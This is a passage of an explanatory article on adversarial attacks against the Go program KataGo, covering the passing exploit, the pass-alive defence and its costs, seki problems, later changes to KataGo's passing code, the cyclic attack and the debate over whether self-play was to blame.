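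The second ban is harmless only under the modified Tromp-Taylor rules. It stops Black from playing c1 to capture the white stone at d1, which makes no difference if the scoring program removes that stone anyway. Under the plain rules, the stone would count for White. An adversary could then gain by leaving stones where KataGo was forbidden to capture them.

### Why the result shows that passing causes the losses

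With the rule switched on, the pass-adversary lost all 1,600 games against Latest in one evaluation and all 1,000 in another. An adversary with a true win rate of 0.2 percent would have about a 4 percent chance of losing 1,600 games in a row.

Latest had the same weights with and without the rule, so it presumably misjudged the same kinds of position. If the adversary had also been winning another way, such as by capturing groups that KataGo rated as safe, it should have kept winning some games under the rule.

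The adversary had trained only against opponents that were free to pass, so its search may have kept predicting passes that the rule no longer allowed, and it could have lost through bad planning. The simple hard-coded programs help to answer this objection because they do not predict their opponent's moves. Edge and Random had won every game against the older checkpoint cp127 without search, but they won none once cp127 had the rule.

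Only Mirror, which copies the opponent's moves across a diagonal, still won occasionally. Wang and colleagues list mirroring as a separate known weakness of Go programs. A program that has not trained against it must find, by chance, a good move that also breaks the symmetry. It usually does in a long game, but not always.

The rule makes KataGo play on until it has achieved the large win it predicts, but does not correct its estimates. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes beginners who have similar protection by accident. They hurry to capture stones that the opponent could not save, which wastes moves but prevents an adversary from using those stones later. When they learn that the stones are already dead, they stop capturing them and lose the protection.

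### How much strength it costs

Wang and colleagues consider the defended version about as strong as the original. They tested this by playing the two against each other, both without search and with 2,048 visits per move. A win rate p corresponds to a difference in Elo rating of

```
difference = 400 · log10(p / (1 − p))
```

Without search, the defended version won 456 of 1,000 games, which corresponds to a rating difference of about −31 Elo points. Two equal players would win 500 games each on average, with a standard deviation of about 16 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the result is 2.8 standard deviations below an even score.

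| Search | Games won by the defended version | Rating difference | Chance of a result at least this uneven between equal players |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 456 of 1,000 | −31 | 0.6% |
| 2,048 visits | 461 of 1,000 | −27 | 1.5% |
| Both together | 917 of 2,000 | −29 | 0.02% |

These calculations assume that the games were independent and that each version played each colour equally often. If both assumptions hold, the rule almost certainly weakens KataGo a little, probably by 14 to 44 points.

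Thirty points is a small difference for a program whose strength depends heavily on search. Wang and colleagues estimate that an earlier KataGo network gains about 834 points when its visits increase from 1,600 to 80,000, or roughly 148 points for each doubling. At that rate, about 15 percent more visits would make up the 30 points. "About as strong" is therefore fair, although the two versions are probably not equal.

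To account for the whole difference, the rule would have to turn wins into losses in about four of every hundred games. In some of these, KataGo may have needed to pass when the rule forbade it, but Wang and colleagues do not break down the losses by cause.

### Longer games and hand-coded knowledge

In the first version of their experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the rule lengthened the average game against the adversary from 95 moves to 421. Professional games typically last 211 moves. A full-sized board has 361 points, so a 421-move game must include captures or many passes by the adversary.

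The rule is tiresome for human opponents because it makes KataGo keep playing when the result is no longer in doubt. KataGo may also keep placing stones in an opponent's territory that will clearly die. This makes the rule impractical as a default for a program used mainly to play against and teach people.

Longer games also require more computation for research. Tseng and colleagues turned the rule on whenever they trained an adversary against a victim with fewer than 100 visits, to keep the adversary from learning the passing trick. In one training run, several games reached KataGo's limit of 1,600 moves, so the team cut the limit to 900 on the full-sized board.

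Later in the same run, the adversary learned to reach the shorter limit by prolonging fights over repeated captures. The program then scored the board as it stood. Tseng and colleagues worried that the adversary could hold a position that would win if the game stopped there but lose if the players finished it, as in the passing exploit. They began counting games that reached the limit as losses for the adversary, and the share of such games fell from 59 to 22 percent. When they made the penalty larger than for any ordinary loss, the share fell to zero.

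Wang and colleagues also object that the rule depends on human knowledge of Go. Someone had to work out what makes a group uncapturable and write a program to detect such groups. One of AlphaZero's main advances over the original AlphaGo was not needing such knowledge. Other settings may also have no simple test for when a program should be allowed to stop.

KataGo already relied on some hand-coded knowledge. Neural networks for Go often misread ladders, which are long chases in which the fleeing player has only one escape move at each step. KataGo's developers fixed this with separate code that works out ladders and gives the result to the network. The pass-alive defence is a similar fix, and both were possible only because people already knew about the mistakes.

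### Seki, where KataGo needs to pass

In a seki, or mutual life, neither player can capture the other's stones by moving first, and whichever player tries loses their own. This constructed example is in the bottom-left corner of a larger board. The black stones in column a and at b4 and c4 belong to a living group, as do the white stones in column e and at d4:

```
4  B  B  B  W  W
3  B  W  W  B  W
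2  B  W  .  B  W
1  B  W  .  B  W
   a  b  c  d  e
```

White's four stones at b1, b2, b3 and c3 have only two liberties, c1 and c2. Black's three stones in column d have the same two. If Black plays c1, White plays c2 and captures four stones, including the one just played. If White plays c1, Black plays c2 and captures five. Both players should leave the two points empty for the rest of the game.

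Under area scoring, White gets four points for its stones here and Black gets three, while the two shared liberties reach both colours and count for neither. If Black mistakenly plays c1 and White captures, White gets all nine points, and its lead in this part of the board grows from one point to nine. Six points of that eight-point change come from Black's original three, which count twice because Black loses them and White gains them. The other two come from the shared liberties.

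The pass-alive defence can force KataGo to make this mistake. Neither c1 nor c2 is in anyone's pass-alive territory, so KataGo may not pass while it can legally play there. Once it has nothing else to play, it has to fill one of the two points and lose its stones. The option that ends a game once the whole board is pass-alive does not prevent this, because a seki never meets that condition.

Wang and colleagues published a full-sized example in which KataGo is to move as Black. There is a seki in the bottom-left corner, and all the other large groups are safe. Both the undefended Latest and the defended version were given 128 visits. The undefended Latest passes and eventually wins by 8.5 points. The defended version plays one of the two shared liberties, and White takes the other, captures Black's stones and wins by 25.5 points.

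If nothing else on the board changes, the score shifts by 34 points against Black, by the same calculation as in the small example. Two of those points come from the shared liberties, and the other 32 are twice the 16 points that Black had held in the corner.

More search would not prevent this mistake, because the search already ranks the pass first and the rule then overrides it. The rule applies only to the final choice of move, so the search also seems to treat passing as an option on later turns. KataGo may therefore enter a seki without accounting for the trouble the rule could cause there.

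The team found the problem when they trained another adversary against the defended Latest. They started it from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights, and it learned to set up similar sekis repeatedly. It lost to the undefended Latest, so the defence had created the weakness that this adversary exploited.

Tseng and colleagues found a related problem with conservativePass, a KataGo setting. One of their adversaries began games by passing several times. When the adversary played Black, KataGo could have passed too and won immediately by komi, but the setting prevented this. KataGo then played on and lost to a different attack. With the setting off, the adversary's strategy no longer worked when it played Black.

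### A narrower rule

A rule based on the score could avoid both the published seki mistake and much of the unnecessary play. Before passing, KataGo would count the board as if the opponent passed too, and would have to play on only if it was behind. This rule would let KataGo pass in the seki example, where it is ahead by 8.5 points, but not in the pass-adversary's games, where it is behind on the count.

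KataGo would still need to avoid filling in its own territory, and if it were behind, it might still have to play in a seki. It would also need a way to end games that it had really lost. But the rule would let KataGo pass once it had captured enough stones to be ahead, instead of requiring it to settle the whole board.

Another rule would make KataGo capture the stones it considers dead before it passes. Its network already predicts which stones are dead, and KataGo uses these predictions to propose removing stones on Go servers. Stones in a seki are not dead, so KataGo would leave them alone if the predictions were accurate. The rule would rely on the network's predictions in unfamiliar positions, but Latest's predicted winning margins suggest that it correctly recognizes most of the adversary's scattered stones as dead.

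### Search, training and different scoring

Search is the simplest of the other remedies. At 32 visits, Latest stopped losing to the pass-adversary, and search also makes KataGo stronger in ordinary games. With search, KataGo can also avoid passing when a pass would lose and still pass when it would win, as the published seki shows. But each move then takes up to 32 network evaluations instead of one.

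A second remedy is to train KataGo on boards full of dead stones, so that the network learns to judge them without search. KataGo's developers use this approach against the later cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues report that since December 2022, the developers have started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on that attack.

Training should work better against the passing exploit, because the search used in KataGo's training games would normally find the refutation as soon as a game started from such a position. The policy head could then learn to avoid the pass, and the value head would be trained on the game's actual result. But nobody appears to have published this experiment for this exploit.

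Training can also weaken the program more than the hard-coded rule does. Tseng and colleagues retrained Latest through nine rounds of attack and defence, with 18 percent of the games in each defence round played against an adversary. They estimate that the final version was 107 points weaker than the original at 4,096 visits, over three times the loss from the pass-alive defence. They deliberately used far more adversarial games than KataGo's developers do, so a smaller share might weaken the program much less.

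Training a program against one attack may also leave it vulnerable to others. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a simulated robot against its adversary, repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beat it. The pass-alive defence gives a firmer guarantee against early passes, because KataGo cannot make the forbidden pass however badly its network misjudges the position.

A third remedy changes the scoring rules so that an early pass does less harm. Under territory scoring with cleanup, KataGo can still capture dead stones after passing, and it can also pass in a seki. But it must capture the dead stones eventually. According to KataGo's rules page, two passes in a row also end each cleanup phase, so a program that kept passing could still leave the stones on the board and lose.

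Even with cleanup, according to the rules page, a player can prolong the game considerably in some sekis involving two repeated-capture fights, which is inconvenient for self-play. Cleanup also does not help a program in a tournament that uses the Tromp-Taylor rules.

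## How the fix was received and what followed

Wang and colleagues built the pass-alive defence into their own modified copy of KataGo, but David Wu apparently saw little need for a similar fix in the official program. One participant in the online debate, who had followed Wu's conversations with other Go programmers on a chat server, reported that the exploit did not trouble Wu. By this account, Wu thought that it occurred only in artificial positions and that search, which removed it almost completely, was a perfectly good fix.

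This account is second-hand, but Wu's own comments also showed more curiosity than alarm. In xutw21's Reddit thread on the work of Wang and colleagues, he wrote that he would not be very surprised if the attack could be scaled up to beat KataGo at 1,500 visits. He was at least as interested in training the network on more of these positions, so that it learned both to avoid the first pass and to expect the second, and then attacking it again. If a slightly different adversary could still win, the training would have given only narrow protection.

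### Later changes to KataGo's passing code

KataGo's developers have since changed how its search handles passes, apparently for other reasons. The 2023 release notes for version 1.12.4, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, introduce a setting called enablePassingHacks and describe it as "a crude hack". It deals with positions that the network badly misjudges but that search would normally get right. If the search tries a pass for KataGo, the opponent can pass too and end the game. Further visits to that finished game return the same result and give no information about the moves the network misjudged, so the search may take much longer to correct the mistake or never do so.

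In the 2022 exploit, two consecutive passes allowed the search to detect that KataGo was about to lose, but in the positions that enablePassingHacks addresses, they kept the search from finding the right answer.

Version 1.12.4 also made the search distinguish better between rules that require players to capture dead stones before the game ends and rules that do not. According to the release notes, both changes addressed a rare oddity noticed in recent versions only a week or two earlier. They therefore do not appear to be a late patch for the exploit, which had been public since November 2022, although the dispute over it centres on the same difference between rules.

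KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) heads a list of releases that includes three more changes to the search:

- In April 2025, a setting called enableMorePassingHacks began to make the search examine both passing and playing on whenever a pass would end the game, provided that it has enough visits.
- In June 2025, the developers fixed faulty search behaviour that occurred with some of the passing-hack options.
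- In October 2025, they stopped applying a correction called subtree value bias to positions that follow a pass. It uses errors found in one part of the search to adjust estimates elsewhere when the local pattern of stones is the same, and a pass has no local pattern to match.

The April 2025 setting is the most relevant to the exploit, although the notes do not mention the exploit. KataGo's network assigns a low probability to the opponent's pass, so a shallow search can miss the danger. The setting should make the search try that pass anyway.

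These changes affect only play with search, so they cannot show whether KataGo's current network would still make the losing pass without it. The default settings also matter when repeating the experiment with search. KataGo turns both settings on when it connects to other Go software or analyses games, but enablePassingHacks was off by default everywhere else when it was introduced. That would include the match command, which Wang and colleagues used for most of their games.

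### Training against the defended version

The defence did what Wang and colleagues had written it for. In *Pass attack*, they report that training against defended victims "worked surprisingly well".

The new adversary could no longer win by provoking an early pass. It began training against checkpoint 39, a much weaker opponent than the pass-adversary had started with, and one with only 6 blocks, the same as the adversary itself. It then trained against ten more checkpoints, up to Latest, all with the defence switched on. After that, Wang and colleagues kept Latest as the opponent and increased its search in stages, from 2 visits per move to as many as 131,072.

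The training took 2,223 V100-days, about 109 times the computation used for the pass-adversary and 14 percent of the estimate for Latest. The number of games rose only elevenfold, to about a million, but the later games each took a lot of computation because KataGo searched deeply before every move. In the first version of the paper, the team had written that they lacked the resources to train against a searching victim.

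The result was the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it while KataGo still considers it safe. At 4,096 visits, a superhuman level, it beat the undefended Latest in 97.3 percent of games and the defended version in 95.7 percent, so it hardly mattered whether KataGo was free to pass. *Cyclic attack*, a page on the project's website, explains that games against the defended version usually continue until every point on the board is pass-alive. By then, human players and a scoring program would agree on the winner. In six sample games against the defended version without search, the adversary won by 106.5 to 137.5 points. The attack still works at 10 million visits, so even very deep search is not a practical defence.

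The new attack changed some critics' opinion of the project. In November 2022, a poster on a Go forum was excited by the announcement but did not consider the passing exploit a real win. The poster wanted to see a "true" attack on KataGo and was not sure one was possible. When the team published the cyclic attack, one commenter looked at the first sample game and concluded that KataGo had made a very serious blunder, which answered the complaint that the attack relied on a technicality. The commenter thought many readers of the first version would have expected any convincing attack to need either a technicality or a version of KataGo with very little search.

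Wu also took training against the cyclic attack more seriously. In December 2022, he wrote that he had spent several hours manually adding positions to KataGo's training. Many showed the same ring of stones with different numbers of liberties, so that the network could learn when a ring was in danger.

By May 2023, this training had helped a great deal against the original attack. *Early adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that a newer KataGo network beat the original cyclic adversary in 94.1 percent of 2,000 games without search. The team then trained the adversary further against networks that had received this training, and it won 47 percent of 400 games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The team contrasts this result with the passing exploit, which it had patched by hand.

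### From the headline to an appendix

The passing exploit was the main result of the first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. The abstract described how the adversary tricks KataGo into ending the game too early, and both games in the opening figure showed this. Wang and colleagues led with the same attack in their abstract for the deep reinforcement learning workshop.

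In the first version, the team conceded that Go might be unusually easy to exploit because a game normally ends when both players pass. They pointed out that this kind of failure could not happen in chess, which ends at checkmate. They also suggested that search might be a viable defence if nobody found a better way to attack programs that use it. The cyclic attack made both points less important, since it relies on capturing stones and works against deep search.

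In the final version, the title had changed from "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman" and the abstract no longer mentioned passing. The passing exploit still has a short section and half of the opening figure, but the detailed analysis is in an appendix. Another appendix, drawn largely from discussions with Wu, lists known failures of Go programs: ladders, miscounted liberties, complicated openings, rings and mirrored play, but not early passing.

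The changelog in the final version also partly explains the exploit's much lower win rates against a searching KataGo. For the second version, the team repeated their tests of the pass-adversary "with configurations more similar to those used in actual match-play". This change is the most likely reason the exploit no longer worked at 32 visits. The changelog does not list the settings, so it is unclear how far Wu was right to suspect a bug in KataGo's match code.

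In the final version, the team adds to its earlier objections that the defence is "of limited effectiveness", because training against it produced the cyclic adversary. This criticism is fair if the aim is to make KataGo hard to beat by any method, but the defence did stop early passing. It also did not create the weakness to the cyclic attack, since that attack works slightly better against the undefended version.

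In July 2023, the team called the passing exploit the less impressive of their two exploits, because a hard-coded rule could stop it. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, they still defend it as an interesting result for machine learning. They argue that KataGo has no built-in information about how people play, so the exploit's failure under human scoring is largely a coincidence. They also suggest that this coincidence kept the weakness hidden for years, since players would probably have found it if it had won them games.

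Luck may be too strong a word, because KataGo also trained with territory scoring, which gives a player a chance to capture dead stones after passing. Its training therefore rewarded some of what human players expect. But the second suggestion is plausible, because people who saw KataGo pass in such a position would have removed the dead stones, recorded a win for it, and had no reason to report a fault.

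### How readers confused the two attacks

The two attacks appeared in successive versions of the same paper, so people who had read about the first often assumed that later news was about it too. When Kellin Pelrine's wins against strong Go programs attracted attention in early 2023, one commenter dismissed them as the result of a technicality, linked to the November debate, and complained that people often spread results without checking them carefully. Another reader replied that Pelrine had used a different attack, based on a real blind spot, and the first commenter added a note that the comment was probably wrong. A third person in the discussion was unsure whether the attacks were the same.

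Even a careful account, the February 2023 explainer *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, mixed up the dates. It describes the passing trick as one of "a couple of uninteresting exploits" and concentrates on the cyclic attack, but it says the team announced an adversary that won 72 percent of its games against KataGo with 10 million visits in November 2022. The paper published that month contained only the passing exploit.

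The team's July 2023 post may also have caused confusion. It describes the adversary passing first and KataGo passing in reply, whereas in the paper KataGo passes first. A reader who knew only the post could reasonably have suspected that the cause was KataGo's friendly-passing setting, which applies to replies to a pass.

### What later robustness research did about passing

Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attacks, still guarded against early passing in 2024. They used the pass-alive defence for victims that searched little, and they switched on enablePassingHacks in their final settings for the victims. Their main results come from victims with at least 512 visits, far more than the 32 that had stopped the pass-adversary.

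Their nine rounds of retraining also produced a network that could help explain the original mistake. The games in those rounds used only Tromp-Taylor rules, and the team turned off a setting that makes KataGo search less when one side is clearly losing. The earlier mix of scoring rules and the reduced search may both have made it harder for Latest to learn that an early pass can lose the game. If the pass-adversary did much worse against the retrained network without search, that would suggest that at least one of these two factors had contributed. The comparison would not isolate their effect, however, because the retrained network had also played many games against cyclic adversaries.

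A poster on the Go forum had wondered whether training could eventually remove all such weaknesses. Unlike the tiny changes that fool image classifiers, every known attack on Go programs fell into a category that people could understand, such as passing or rings of stones. Perhaps a program could learn to counter these categories one at a time until no obvious weakness was left.

Tseng and colleagues' results give this idea only limited support. They found that a program could learn fairly easily to resist any particular adversary. After Wu added examples of two new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, one adversary's win rate fell from 65 to 3 percent and the other's from 91 percent to zero. But another adversary then beat the May 2024 network in 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits, using a larger ring. The network had therefore not learned a general defence even within one category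 that people find easy to understand.

The "gift" attack, one of the two that Wu had added, works without a ring. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one in return, but the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. This brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. Like the passing exploit, the attack relies on a rule that KataGo's network receives information about, since one of its inputs marks moves that would illegally repeat a position. But agreeing on dead stones at the end would not save KataGo, because it loses stones on the board. The attack won 91 percent of games at 512 visits and became less effective with much deeper search.

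### Whether the weakness was already known

Some researchers in multi-agent systems, the study of how several decision-makers interact, objected instead that the 2022 paper's finding was not new. They did not dispute that the exploit was real. One wrote that the failure of simple self-play to produce unexploitable strategies was "textbook level material", and that others had studied better methods for decades. This critic hoped researchers would work on new problems instead of rediscovering known facts by experiment.

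The team replied that they could see why a specialist would be unsurprised, but that most of the machine learning experts they had consulted had expected the attack to fail. Gleave later remembered opinion as more evenly divided. The team also argued that if self-play systems were so easy to exploit, more people needed to know, because self-play was still widely used and had produced famous successes, including AlphaZero and OpenAI Five.

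One participant in the online debate found this reasonable by the usual standards of machine learning, but wanted AI safety researchers to do better. Because these researchers work partly in their own community, they are especially likely to duplicate existing work.

The first version of the paper had cited work showing that self-play may not settle down in games where strategies beat each other in a cycle. That theory allowed for a weakness, but did not show that KataGo had one that a small network could find in 12 days on a single graphics processor. The first version also cited one method of making programs harder to exploit, population-based training, which had helped but took much longer than ordinary training. The final version adds others, including policy-space response oracles, which keeps a growing collection of strategies and trains each new one against a mixture of the others,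 and counterfactual regret minimization, which had helped programs beat professional poker players.

The cyclic attack also raised the question of whether self-play was to blame. Wu suspected the design of KataGo's network, which was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. Wu suggested that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals along the stones, which works for a branching group but can count the same liberties repeatedly around a ring. Large rings in real danger are so rare in ordinary games that training would do little to correct the mistake.

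Tseng and colleagues tested whether the convolutional design was the cause by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which does not restrict each layer to neighbouring points. An adversary trained against it still won 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. They conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause and that self-play is a likely one, because a program that only plays equally strong copies of itself may never explore such positions. This supports the multi-agent researchers' diagnosis. However, the transformer was trained much less thoroughly than KataGo, and they do not rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the mistake.
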